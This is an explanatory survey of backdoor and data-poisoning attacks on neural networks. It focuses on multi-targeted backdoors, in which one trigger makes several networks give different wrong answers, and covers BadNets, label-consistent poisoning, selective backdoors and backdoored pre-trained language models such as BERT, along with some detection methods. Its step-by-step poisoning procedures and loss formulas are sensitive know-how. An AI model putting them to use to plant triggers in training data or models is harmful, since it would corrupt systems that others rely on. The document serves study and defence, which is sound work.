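# Multi-targeted backdoor attacks on several neural networks, and how to identify them

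## What a backdoor is, and what it means to target several networks

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by an attacker, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network gives the answers its users expect, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. In a multi-targeted backdoor attack, one trigger works on several networks and makes each of them give a different wrong answer. Kwon, Yoon and Park (2020) proposed the attack in *Multi-Targeted Backdoor* and illustrated it with a road sign that one network classifies as a stop sign and three others classify as a left-turn, a right-turn and a U-turn sign.

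Research on backdoors dates from 2017. Most of it concerns image classifiers, and the standard definitions come from there.

### How poisoned samples teach a second rule

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns one label from a fixed list, such as 0 to 9 for handwritten digits. The network computes a score for each label, and f(x) is the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, which are often millions of adjustable numbers. A developer sets the weights using a training set of images x with their correct labels y. A loss function measures how far the network's scores are from the correct label, and the training algorithm changes the weights little by little until the total loss over the training set is small. The network's rule for recognising a 7 therefore comes from fitting the weights to the examples, without anyone writing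 it down.

Suppose an attacker takes some of the training images, pastes a small white square into the corner of each and changes their labels to 0. These altered examples are called poisoned samples. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the resulting loss as the sum over the clean examples plus the sum over the poisoned ones. The usual training procedure minimises both together, so the network must learn to tell digits apart in clean images and to output 0 whenever the white square is present, whatever the digit. These two requirements hardly conflict, because clean images do not contain the square. An honest developer who trains on this data can therefore end up with a network that does both.

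This attack relies largely on the false label. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tried adding the trigger only to images that already belonged to the class the attacker wanted, so that every label stayed correct. The attack mostly failed. Even at 25 per cent poisoning, its success rate passed 50 per cent for only one class. The network could already classify those images by their ordinary features, so linking the trigger to the label barely reduced its loss. Turner and colleagues then distorted the images slightly before adding the trigger, which made the ordinary features harder to use, and the attack worked with labels that still looked right to a human.

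An attacker has a reason to go to this trouble, since false labels are fairly easy to find. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean examples, then took a training set of 50,000 images with 100 poisoned samples and ranked the images by how badly they fitted the classifier. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poisoned ones.

### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is the best-known early demonstration of a backdoor attack. It considers customers who pay an outside firm to train a network, or download a trained one, and so never see the training.

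Their first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The original network classified 99.5 per cent of them correctly. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues had checked that this corner was always dark in the original images, so the trigger could not occur by accident. They copied randomly chosen training images, added the bright pixel and a false label to each copy, and retrained the network with the copies included. They repeated this for all 90 combinations of true digit and false label. On clean images the error rate rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell slightly. On images with the pixel, the network failed to give the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09 per cent of the time.

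The backdoored network behaves like two digit recognisers side by side, one that gives the correct labels and one that gives the attacker's, plus a small detector that switches between them when it finds the bright pixel. The attacker cannot deliver these as separate parts because the customer specifies the network's architecture, so they all have to fit into the weights of one ordinary network. In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that appeared to respond only to the trigger.

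They then used photographs of American traffic signs in three categories: stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, and each was meant to make the network label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. This worked on 90.3 per cent of stop signs with the yellow square, 94.2 per cent with the bomb and 93.7 per cent with the flower. Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 per cent for the three backdoored networks, against 90.0 per cent for a network without a backdoor. They also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. This shows that a trigger on a real object can work when photographed, though one photograph is little evidence of how well it works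 in rain, at a distance or from odd angles.

Later triggers are often much harder to notice. Guo and colleagues describe an attack on face recognition in which the trigger is a pair of black-framed glasses. It succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time when about one in 10,000 training images was poisoned. Another trigger in their survey slightly warps the whole picture without adding an object.

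### Two aims, two measurements

It helps to write the trigger as a function T, where T(x) is the image x with the trigger added. For a sticker, T replaces a few pixels and leaves the rest alone; for a warp, it moves all of them. Let t be the target class, the wrong answer that the attacker wants. The attacker then has two aims:

- f(x) = y on clean inputs, so that the network appears sound;
- f(T(x)) = t on inputs with the trigger.

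Neither holds for every image, so researchers report two rates. Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs for which f(x) = y. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs for which f(T(x)) = t, counting only inputs whose true label is not t. Turner and colleagues include this exclusion in their formula. Without it, an accurate network that ignored the trigger would score about 10 per cent on a test with ten equally common classes, because it would correctly classify the images that belong to t.

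Under these definitions, a test on clean data cannot reveal a backdoor. In the scenario Gu and colleagues describe, the customer keeps a private set of test images and accepts the network if its accuracy reaches some threshold. None of those images contains the trigger, so the customer never computes f(T(x)). Two networks can have the same clean accuracy while one has an attack success rate near zero and the other near 100 per cent. A larger clean test set would measure clean accuracy more precisely, but it still wouldn't measure the attack success rate.

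A backdoor can reduce accuracy so little that even a careful customer may not notice. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured this effect on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. They used three simple classifiers that are not neural networks: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest. With a white square of three by three pixels as the trigger, the attack success rate was between 96.7 and 100 per cent in every condition. Clean accuracy on MNIST never fell by more than 1.15 percentage points, and three of the nine backdoored classifiers scored slightly better than their clean counterparts. By comparison, when a fifth of the MNIST training images had random false labels and no trigger, the accuracy of logistic regression fell by about 7 points.

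The largest drop in accuracy from a backdoor was 3.3 points, for the support vector machine on Fashion-MNIST with a fifth of the training set poisoned. Khan and Abusaqer could measure the drop because they had also trained a clean version. A customer usually has no clean version to compare against, and on a test set of 2,000 images, the size used here, a difference of less than a point is hard to tell from chance.

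Guessing the trigger is no easier. Even if a tester knew that it was a black-and-white pattern of three by three pixels in an MNIST image, they would have 512 patterns and 676 positions to try, or about 346,000 combinations. Real triggers can be any colour, size or shape. One way to avoid trying every combination is trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for the pattern.

### Three meanings of "multi-target"

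Researchers use "multi-target" and similar terms for attacks that have little in common. The examples below use a speed-limit sign, a yellow sticker, a blue sticker, and four networks, A to D. The subscript k numbers the networks, and j numbers the triggers.

| Kind of backdoor | Networks affected | Output for the speed-limit sign | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-network multi-target backdoor | A | Yellow sticker: "stop". Blue sticker: "left turn" | f(T_j(x)) = t_j |
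| Shared trigger, same target class | A, B, C, D | Yellow sticker: "stop" from all four | f_k(T(x)) = t |
| Multi-targeted backdoor | A, B, C, D | Yellow sticker: "stop" from A, "left turn" from B, "right turn" from C, "U-turn" from D | f_k(T(x)) = t_k, with a different t_k for each network |

Most papers on multi-targeted backdoors are about a single network with several target classes. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes a network with a backdoor for every label in its dataset, and *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022) gives each target class several triggers, any one of which is enough to cause that output. One trigger can also produce several target classes if the wrong answer depends on the true one. In 2017, Gu and colleagues trained a network to classify each triggered digit i as i + 1, and it gave the intended wrong answer more than 99 per cent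 of the time. Rajabi, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022), in *Trojan Horse Training for Breaking Defenses against Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning*, call this kind of attack a "multi-target backdoor", and separately mention an earlier procedure for making different models output different classes on the same trigger.

A shared trigger activates backdoors in more than one network. If the target class is the same in all of them, the networks make the same mistake, so all four classifiers in a vote would label the speed-limit sign "stop". With a multi-targeted backdoor, the four would output different labels. An operator who runs them side by side could notice the disagreement, but the owner of network B, who has only B, could not. The networks also do not need the same list of labels. Each t_k comes from its own network's list, so one trigger could in principle make one network output the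 wrong traffic sign and another the wrong face.

### What the attacker must control

*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) sorts backdoor attacks by whether the victim got a dataset, a training service or a finished model from someone else. The attacker's control increases in that order. An attacker can reach several networks in three ways.

An attacker who controls the training of each network can choose each target class separately, as Kwon and colleagues did in their experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Controlling a single pre-trained model can be enough if all the networks derive from it, since a pre-trained model is a general network that others download and adapt to their own tasks. However, the attacker may not know which label a trigger will produce after the adaptation, as *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) acknowledges. If the networks share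 a training dataset, the attacker only needs to get poisoned samples into it, for instance by leaving them on the web for automated collectors to pick up. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues describe this weakness in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020).

### What a defender can ask

While a network is in use, a defender may want to know whether a particular input x carries a trigger. *TED++* (2025) likens this check to a firewall, which stops suspicious inputs before they do harm. The check has to be fast because it runs on every input, and Guo and colleagues point out that in a self-driving car there is little time for it. If the check finds no trigger in an input, the network may still have a backdoor.

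Whether this network has a backdoor depends on f, and someone can check for one before the network goes into service and before any attacker has used the trigger. TrojAI, a research programme of the American intelligence agency IARPA, focused mainly on this question. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that it did so because the typical user gets a model from a vendor or a public repository and can see little or none of the training data. A developer who has the training data can also examine the data, as Turner and colleagues did with their 300 images.

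Testing networks one at a time does not show whether they share a backdoor, because two networks may have unrelated triggers planted by different attackers. To establish a shared trigger, the defender needs evidence that a single T produces a target class in both, so that f_1(T(x)) = t_1 and f_2(T(x)) = t_2 for most inputs x. A defender who has already recovered a trigger from one network can add it to clean images and run them through the other. In a multi-targeted attack t_2 differs from t_1, so the defender has to check whether the second network's outputs concentrate on any wrong class, not just t_1.

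## The 2020 experiment: one trigger, four networks, four wrong answers

In April 2020, Kwon and colleagues described the multi-targeted backdoor in a five-page article in the Japanese journal *IEICE Transactions on Information and Systems*. The three researchers worked at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), the Korea Military Academy and Sejong University. In their example, four networks, A to D, classify the same road sign in four different ways.

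An attacker might want one trigger to cause different errors when several machines read the same object. *Multi-Targeted Poisoning Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Kwon and Cho, 2022) describes three enemy autonomous vehicles that meet one altered traffic sign, which makes A turn left, B stop and C turn right. If all three misread the sign as "stop", they would probably halt together, but different errors could send one vehicle across another's path. A shared trigger also needs only one sticker. With a separate sticker for each vehicle, the attacker would have to know which vehicle was coming or crowd all the stickers onto the sign.

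### How the attacker trains the networks

The attacker must be able to add data to the training set of every network and choose the labels. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Choose one trigger, T, and a target class for each network. In the example, t_A is "stop", t_B is "left turn", t_C is "right turn" and t_D is "U-turn".
2. Take some of network A's training images, add the trigger to each and change the labels to "stop". Do the same for B, C and D, using each network's own target class as the label.
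3. Train each network on its clean images together with its own poisoned samples.
4. Measure each network's clean accuracy and attack success rate.

The same triggered photograph of a speed-limit sign can appear in all four training sets, with a different false label in each. But within each set the false label is always the same, so each network has a consistent rule to learn.

The loss for each network has the same form as for an ordinary backdoor. Let θ_k stand for the weights of network k, and let ℓ be the loss on a single image. Then

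L_k(θ_k) = Σ ℓ(x, y; θ_k) + Σ ℓ(T(x), t_k; θ_k)

The first sum covers the clean images and the second covers the poisoned samples. Only the label in the second sum changes from one network to the next.

A common choice for ℓ is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the training label. Suppose network A has not yet learned the trigger, and for a speed-limit sign with the sticker it gives a probability of 0.90 to "speed limit" and 0.02 to "stop". The poisoned label is "stop", so the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. The same sign without the sticker has the label "speed limit" and a loss of −ln 0.90, or about 0.1. The triggered image therefore changes the weights much more than the clean one does. The images differ only in the sticker, so the network can reduce the large loss without increasing the small one only by responding to the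 sticker. Once A gives "stop" a probability of 0.99 on triggered signs, their loss is about 0.01. Network B learns the trigger in the same way, but its poisoned label is "left turn".

### Perfect success on small images

Kwon and colleagues used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for the experiments; road signs appear only in the example. The attack success rate was 100 per cent on both datasets. Clean accuracy was 97.18 per cent on MNIST and 91.1 per cent on Fashion-MNIST.

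The networks thus responded to the trigger more reliably than they recognised digits or clothes. Handwriting varies from person to person, and a shirt can look much like a coat in a small grey picture, but an attacker can use a computer to add an identical trigger every time.

A success rate of 100 per cent means that the attack never failed on the images tested. If it worked on all of 1,000 independent images, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 10,000 images the limit would be about 0.03 per cent, though either rate would be low enough for an attacker.

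Clean accuracy is harder to interpret without a clean network of the same design for comparison. The clean digit network in the BadNets experiments classified 99.5 per cent of MNIST images correctly, about 2.3 percentage points more than the 97.18 per cent in the 2020 experiment. The backdoor may have reduced accuracy, but it seems more likely that the networks were less accurate to begin with, since the BadNets backdoors never raised the error rate on clean digits by more than 0.17 points. A customer who compared the network with published MNIST results might still ask why it was less accurate.

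### Four ordinary backdoors that share a trigger

The four networks have no weights in common. If we add up their losses, we get

L = L_A(θ_A) + L_B(θ_B) + L_C(θ_C) + L_D(θ_D)

and each set of weights appears in only one term. Changing θ_A cannot raise or lower the loss of B, C or D. Minimising the total is therefore the same as minimising the four losses separately, and the attacker could train A this year and B the next. The attack consists of four ordinary backdoors for which the attacker happens to have chosen the same trigger.

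Gu and colleagues had already produced networks like this in 2017, although they did not present them as a set. Their bright-pixel experiment covered nine false labels for the digit 7, which gives nine networks with the same trigger and different wrong answers. Four of those networks, given a 7 with the bright pixel, would almost always return four different wrong digits. Each backdoor covered only one true digit, but an attacker can extend it by adding the pixel to images of the other digits. Kwon and colleagues' contribution was to consider attacking several networks together and to describe what someone could do with them.

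The task is much harder for an attacker who cannot touch the training. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that an ordinary network, with no backdoor, misclassifies it. To mislead four existing networks in four different ways, the attacker has to find one change δ to the image x that satisfies

f_A(x + δ) = t_A, f_B(x + δ) = t_B, f_C(x + δ) = t_C and f_D(x + δ) = t_D

all at once. Here the networks are fixed and the four conditions compete for the same δ. A change that makes "stop" more probable in A may make "left turn" less probable in B. *Multi-Targeted Adversarial Example in Evasion Attack on Deep Neural Network*, a forerunner from 2018, solved this problem on MNIST by searching for an image that maximised the probability of a different target class in each model. It reached a success rate of 100 per cent, so the conditions can be compatible, at least for small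 images. But the result of each search is a single altered image, and a new image needs a new search. With a backdoor, the attacker fixes T in advance and lets each network's weights adapt to it.

Target classes in the same network also compete for its weights. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (Fortier, Joshi et al., 2025) uses clicking sounds to make a network mistake one speaker for another. The attack targets up to 50 speakers at once, with success rates of up to 95.04 per cent. The same weights have to distinguish the clicks and link each one to its target speaker. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) goes further and trains a separate function that generates a trigger for any class the attacker requests, and *MTAttack* plants several independent triggers in a large vision-language model during a single round of training. *NoiseAttack* (2024) uses the term "multi-targeted"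 differently, for an attack that makes one network assign images of a victim class to several wrong labels.

In Kwon and colleagues' attack, by contrast, adding a fifth network requires one more poisoned training set but does not make the backdoors in networks A to D less reliable. The target classes can be any combination, and the networks can differ in size and design.

The attacker's main difficulty is access. If four companies train their own networks on their own data, the attacker has to get into four training sets and put a different label in each. Poisoning a dataset that all four companies use would not be enough, because every network would learn from the same labels. Someone who already trains networks for several customers, such as a supplier or one of its employees, is best placed to carry out the attack. They would not need to break in, and they would know which target class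 each customer had received.

Because the networks are separate, the owner of network A can check it with a detector for single networks, without access to the others. A's backdoor is an ordinary one, with one trigger and one target class, and B, C and D don't help conceal it. *Neural Cleanse*, for example, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the suspect network.

### Detection by comparison with a clean network

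The abstract of the 2020 article describes how to carry out the attack and reports attack success rates and clean accuracy. It gives no detection method or detection rate, although the subtitle, *Indentifying Backdoor Attack for Multiple Deep Neural Networks* [sic], could suggest a way of finding these attacks. "Identifying" seems to mean pointing out that such an attack is possible.

*Detecting Textual Backdoor Attacks via Class Difference for Text Classification System* (Kwon and Lee, 2025) compares a suspect text classifier with a second one trained on a small set of examples checked by hand. Both classify film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker had poisoned 1 per cent of the suspect classifier's training data with the word "ATTACK", and the classifier gave the wrong answer on every review that began with that word. The second classifier had never learned the trigger, so the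 method flags a review as triggered when the two disagree.

This worked moderately well. Given 1,000 hand-checked examples, the method flagged 394 of 500 triggered sentences from MR, a collection of single-sentence reviews, but also 98 of 500 clean ones. Its accuracy was 79.6 per cent on MR and 83.2 per cent on IMDB, a collection of longer reviews. The false alarms arise because two classifiers often disagree about an ordinary review. They would be a serious problem in practice, where triggers are rare. If one sentence in 1,000 contained the trigger, an operator would have to read about 250 flagged sentences to find one that did.

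The method misses some triggers for a related reason. There are only two possible answers, and the suspect classifier is always wrong on triggered text, so the two classifiers disagree only when the clean one is right. The method therefore misses every triggered review that the clean classifier gets wrong. This would matter less with the ten classes of MNIST, where a clean network's mistake would often differ from the backdoored network's.

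False alarms would also be rarer. When two networks disagree about an image, at least one is wrong. If both have a clean accuracy of 97.18 per cent, each is wrong on 2.82 per cent of clean images, so they can disagree on at most 5.64 per cent.

Kwon and Lee tested one suspect model at a time, but their comparison does not depend on the target class, so an attacker cannot evade it by varying that class. If a defender's clean road-sign network labels the stickered sign "speed limit" and networks A, B, C and D give it four other labels, each of the four disagrees with the clean network.

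The method needs a triggered input, so until someone uses the sticker, the defender sees only the ordinary disagreements. Kwon and Lee also assume that the attacker knows nothing about the clean classifier.

### Choosing which network goes wrong

In the 2020 attack, every network responds to the trigger. In several later studies, the attacker can choose which network to mislead. In *Multi-Model Selective Backdoor Attack with Different Trigger Positions* (Kwon, 2022), the trigger's position determines which network is misled. The average attack success rate was again 100 per cent. Clean accuracy was 97.1 per cent on MNIST and 90.9 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, almost the same as in 2020.

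With two networks and two positions, an ideal selective attack on a speed-limit sign would give these results:

| | Sticker at top left | Sticker at top right |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | "stop" | "speed limit" (correct) |
| Network B | "speed limit" (correct) | "left turn" |

The attacker needs a third term in the loss to get the correct answers in this table. They must train network A on signs with the sticker at top left, labelled "stop", and on signs with the sticker at top right, labelled correctly. Without the second set, A might respond to the sticker wherever it appeared, because image networks commonly apply the same filters across the whole picture.

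The attacker now has to plan the set of networks in advance. If a network C is added later, with its own sticker position at bottom left, A and B won't have been trained to ignore a sticker there, so the attacker may have to retrain both. The 2020 attack doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't need any network to ignore the sticker.

The trigger's position can also determine which class a single network outputs. For example, a sticker at the top right of a sign could make the network output "left turn", and the same sticker at the top left could make it output "right turn". In the table, this single-network multi-target backdoor would fill one row with different wrong answers, whereas the 2020 attack fills one column with them.

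An attacker may want their own network to stay correct while an opponent's fails. In *Friend-safe evasion attack* (2018), Yoon, Kim and colleagues studied this idea with adversarial examples that a friendly classifier still recognises, and proposed using them on a battlefield where both sides have such systems. In *Text Select-Backdoor* (2024), Kwon and Baek turned the idea into a backdoor attack on film-review classifiers. They trained a friend's model and an enemy's model on sentences with the trigger, but only the friend's model got the correct labels. With the trigger at the front of the sentence and about 1 per cent of samples poisoned, the attack succeeded every time against the enemy's model.

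The friend's model was slightly less accurate when the trigger was present, a minor drawback for the attacker. On the MR reviews it classified 85.2 per cent of triggered sentences correctly, against 86.5 per cent of the originals, and on IMDB the figures were 90.6 and 91.2 per cent. The MR test set has 1,067 sentences, so if Kwon and Baek used all of them, the gap is about 14 sentences and could be chance. The IMDB test set has 25,000 reviews, so the gap there would be about 150 reviews, which is less likely to be chance.

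*Multi-Targeted Textual Backdoor Attack* (2025) uses both the trigger word and its position to select a model. The experiments used BERT, a common pre-trained language model, on AG News, a collection of news texts sorted by topic. The trigger words were "ATTACK", "WOW", "HELP" and "GOOD". When the word was at the beginning or end of a sentence and 2 per cent of the samples were poisoned, the average attack success rate was 98.92 per cent and clean accuracy was 94.15 per cent. With the word in the middle, the success rate was lower, at 95.46 per cent, even with 5 per cent of the samples poisoned, and clean accuracy was 93.93 per cent.

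The middle position seems harder, since more poisoning produced a weaker attack. This may be because the first word of a sentence is always in the same place, while the middle moves with the length of the sentence. BERT receives the position of each word as part of its input, so a trigger in a fixed place gives it a more regular signal. Ordinary words also carry a risk for the attacker that the bright pixel in a dark corner does not, because "help" and "good" occur in real news and a sentence that begins with one of them might activate the backdoor by accident.

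Kwon and Cho used no trigger, so a defender who searches for one will not find it. In their attack on the three vehicles, each network learns to give its own wrong answer for inputs the attacker has selected. With 5 per cent malicious data in the training set, the average success rate was 100 per cent on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. Each network can also be trained separately in such an attack. However, the networks misclassify only the inputs they learned, so the attacker cannot mislead the vehicles at a new junction by sticking something on the sign there.

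### Four cameras and four training sets

An attacker working with MNIST images can put the trigger in the same pixels each time, but on a road, one sticker has to work through the cameras of four vehicles, each at a different distance and angle.

This matters more for a multi-targeted backdoor than for an ordinary one, because the attacker may need the trigger to work on every network at once. An average success rate below 100 per cent does not determine how often that happens. In the BadNets traffic-sign experiment, the yellow square worked on 90.3 per cent of stop signs. Suppose that a trigger worked at this rate on each of four networks. If its failures were independent across networks, it would work on all four for about 66 per cent of signs. The figure would be 90.3 per cent if the networks always failed to respond to the same signs, and about 61 per cent if no two ever failed to respond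 to the same sign. A perfect score on MNIST leaves no failures to compare, so it cannot show which case is realistic.

The size of the networks is a smaller worry. Because the four losses do not interact, any experiment that plants an ordinary backdoor in a large network is also evidence about the multi-targeted attack. If the method works reliably on one large network, the attacker can repeat it on three more with the same trigger and other labels. The results with BERT, which had about 110 million parameters in the version Kwon and Lee used, are consistent with this. The digit experiments are therefore not the only reason to take the attack seriously. This helps because Kwon is an author of most of the follow-up studies, and the KAIST repository shows only 19 citations in Web of Science for Kwon and colleagues.

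The most limiting assumption in these experiments is that the attacker fully controls training. The experiments start after the attacker has gained access to every training set, so a success rate of 100 per cent doesn't measure how often an attacker could gain that access. The rate also applies only to the networks as the attacker left them, whereas a customer may train a network further on their own data.

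An attacker can reduce the work by poisoning something that all the victims use. In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024), the attacker backdoors one pre-trained model, and the networks that others build on it for five different tasks inherit the backdoors. The success rates are above 99 per cent, though each target class has its own trigger.

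## One backdoored pre-trained model, many networks built on it

Most developers don't train a language network from scratch. They download a pre-trained model, add a small final layer for their task and fine-tune the result on a few thousand labelled examples. One developer may build a spam filter this way, and another may use the same model to sort film reviews. If the published model contains a backdoor, both networks can inherit it, and the attacker doesn't need to see either developer's data.

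A general language model has no classes for an attacker to target. It turns text into numbers, and each developer later adds a final layer that turns those numbers into labels such as "spam". The usual poisoned samples need a target class, so earlier attackers had to guess the later task. RIPPLES, a 2020 attack on BERT, relied on labelled data from a related task. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) removed the need to guess by linking the trigger to a fixed set of numbers inside the model. Each developer's final layer then turns those numbers into a class.

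### How one vector becomes different classes

BERT adds an extra token to the start of every text x and computes a vector of 768 numbers for it. Classifiers commonly use this vector, called the representation F(x), as a summary of the whole text. The final layer of downstream network k gives each class c a score of w_k,c · F(x) + b_k,c, where w_k,c is a set of weights and b_k,c is a constant. The network outputs the class with the highest score.

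The attacker trains the pre-trained model so that F(T(x)) is close to one fixed vector V, whatever the text x. In network k, the scores for a triggered text are then approximately

score of class c = w_k,c · V + b_k,c

The text x no longer appears in the formula, so the network assigns every triggered text to the same class. Another network has different weights and a different list of classes, so it can map the same V to a different class.

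Suppose the representation has two numbers instead of 768, V is (1, 1) and all the constants are zero. The table shows two final layers that different developers might have trained. Its last column gives the scores for a second trigger, which the attacker has linked to the opposite vector.

| Network | Class | Weights | Score for (1, 1) | Score for (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review classifier | positive | (0.8, 0.3) | **1.1** | −1.1 |
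| Review classifier | negative | (−0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | **−0.2** |
| Spam filter | spam | (0.5, −0.9) | −0.4 | **0.4** |
| Spam filter | not spam | (−0.1, 0.6) | **0.5** | −0.5 |

The first trigger determines the output of both networks, although the attacker trained neither of them. It makes the review classifier output "positive" for any text, because the score for "positive" is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and the score for "negative" is only −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2. It makes the spam filter output "not spam", which scores 0.5 against −0.4 for "spam".

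### The attacker no longer chooses the class

This fits the formula for a multi-targeted backdoor, f_k(T(x)) = t_k, but unlike in Kwon and colleagues' attack, the attacker doesn't choose t_k. Each t_k depends on a final layer that does not exist when the attacker publishes the model. Training that layer on different data, or just from a different random starting point, can produce a different layer and a different class.

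The attacker therefore has to test the finished network, for example by submitting a few texts that contain the trigger and checking the outputs. In the example above, the trigger happens to help an attacker who wants to get spam through the filter. If the filter had mapped V to "spam", the trigger would only have blocked legitimate messages.

Planting a second trigger with the vector −V makes the attack more likely to work. When the constants are zero, reversing the vector reverses the order of the scores, so in a network with two classes the two triggers always produce different answers. This can fail when the constants are not zero. If the spam filter added 1 to every "not spam" score, the scores for (−1, −1) would be 0.4 for "spam" and 0.5 for "not spam", and both triggers would give "not spam".

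With more than two classes, the attacker needs more vectors. Shen and colleagues tried two ways of spreading them out. For the gradual design, they divided the 768 positions into eight blocks and moved from a vector of −1s to a vector of 1s one block at a time, which gives nine vectors. For the other design, they used three blocks and all eight combinations of −1 and 1. They planted each set in BERT, fine-tuned the result, and measured the share of the task's classes that at least one trigger could produce. The table shows the average over ten repetitions. For comparison, the last column shows the expected share if each of eight triggers landed at random on one of n equally likely classes, which is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^8.

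| Dataset | Classes | Nine gradual vectors | Eight corner vectors | Eight random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 75% | 95% | 90% |
| Subjects | 4 | 77.5% | 90% | 90% |
| YouTube | 9 | 45.6% | 67.8% | 61% |

The corner vectors do about as well as random draws would. The gradual vectors do worse, probably because neighbouring vectors differ in only one block and often produce the same class. On YouTube, using 16 corner vectors raised coverage to 82 per cent, which still leaves an average of between one and two of the nine classes that no trigger produces. An attacker can improve the chance of reaching a given class by planting more triggers, but can't choose which class each trigger produces.

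### Planting the vector without labels

To plant the triggers, Shen and colleagues started with two copies of BERT. They froze one as a reference and trained the other. Let h_i be the vector that the trained copy computes for token i, with h_0 for the extra token at the start, and let r_i be the matching vector from the reference copy. The losses are

clean text: Σ MSE(h_i, r_i), over all tokens

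triggered text: MSE(h_0, V) + Σ MSE(h_i, r_i), over all tokens except the first

MSE is the mean squared difference between two vectors. The loss on clean text keeps the model useful, since without it the model might map every text to V. Training for nine triggers used 280,000 samples of Wikipedia text, 100,000 of them clean, and required no labels.

The backdoor was in BERT's processing layers, not its word vectors. When Shen and colleagues combined the word vectors of a clean BERT with the other layers of the backdoored one, triggered text still produced V. The reverse combination behaved like a clean model. In the later layers, the extra token drew heavily on the trigger in the backdoored model but drew on it little in a clean BERT.

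### Success rates on different tasks

Shen and colleagues mostly counted how many times they had to insert a trigger before the answer changed, because one short word may have little effect in a long text. In one test, they planted five short triggers, such as "cf", in separate models and fine-tuned them for nine tasks. The average was between 1.00 and 1.54 insertions for four collections of reviews and three of abusive messages, but 5.02 and 6.17 for two collections of emails used to train spam filters. Length explains only part of this difference, because the Enron emails are about as long as IMDB film reviews but needed more than three times as many insertions.

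For comparison with an earlier attack called NeuBA, they also reported the attack success rate with one trigger at the start of the text. Over six triggers, it ranged from 59.8 to 98.7 per cent and averaged 78.3. NeuBA averaged between 30.6 and 36.1 per cent across its three versions. All these averages are well below the 100 per cent that Kwon and colleagues reported for networks they had trained themselves.

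A shared trigger can also work better in one network than in another. Changing the answer took an average of one insertion of the meaningless string "oqc" in a network fine-tuned on Twitter messages, but 3.09 insertions in a network fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. "Don Quixote" took one insertion in both networks.

The method also works on tasks that label each word separately, such as finding the names in a text. For these tasks, the attacker changes the vectors of all the words. In a network fine-tuned to find names, accuracy on the names fell from 98.47 per cent to zero when the text contained "cf", mostly because the network labelled the names as ordinary words.

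### BadPre: spoiling the representation

BERT learns from unlabelled text by predicting missing words. In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) inserted triggers into Wikipedia sentences and replaced the correct missing word with a random one. They reasoned that a model that predicts nonsense after a trigger would also pass a misleading representation to any final layer. They did not choose a specific vector for the trigger to produce, and the attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a success.

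They then fine-tuned the model for ten tasks. On film reviews, a clean network classified 92.20 per cent of triggered sentences correctly and the backdoored one 51.26 per cent. On a task with three possible relations between two sentences, accuracy fell from 83.92 to 33.02 per cent. Both results are close to chance. The question-answering score fell less, from 74.95 to 60.94. On clean text, most of the backdoored networks lost less than 1 per cent of their score, though one fell from 65.70 to 60.65.

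A network can get such scores by guessing or by giving the same answer to everything. The same answer every time is right about half the time when there are two equally common classes. The backdoored network seems to have done this on at least one of the ten tasks, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases. It was right on 31.62 per cent of triggered pairs, with an F1 score of zero, meaning that it did not correctly identify a single paraphrase. About 32 per cent of the pairs in the usual test set are not paraphrases, so the network must have answered "not a paraphrase" almost every time. In practice, an untargeted backdoor can therefore give a downstream network a fixed wrong answer, much like the one that V produces.

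The attack had almost no effect when it replaced the missing word with its antonym instead of a random word. The backdoored network classified 92.32 per cent of triggered film reviews correctly, slightly more than a clean network achieved on ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because antonyms appear in the same contexts. "The film was good" and "the film was bad" are equally natural, so a model can learn to swap the two words without changing much else.

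### TransTroj: imitating the target class

An attacker who wants a particular answer needs a vector that other people's networks will associate with that answer. TransTroj, the attack that Wang, Guo and colleagues describe in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, takes that vector from real examples of the target class. Suppose the attacker wants triggered pictures to be classified as "sunflower". A good image model gives sunflowers similar representations, and a downstream network trained to recognise sunflowers will learn to connect that region with the label. If triggered pictures fall in the same region, the network will classify them as sunflowers too.

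The attack has three steps:

1. Download ten pictures of the target class and average their representations in the clean model. Call the average r.
2. Search for a faint pattern that moves the representations of ordinary pictures towards r when the attacker adds it to them. The pattern can change each pixel by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. This pattern is the trigger.
3. Train the model to bring the triggered pictures still closer to r, while keeping the representations of clean pictures as they were.

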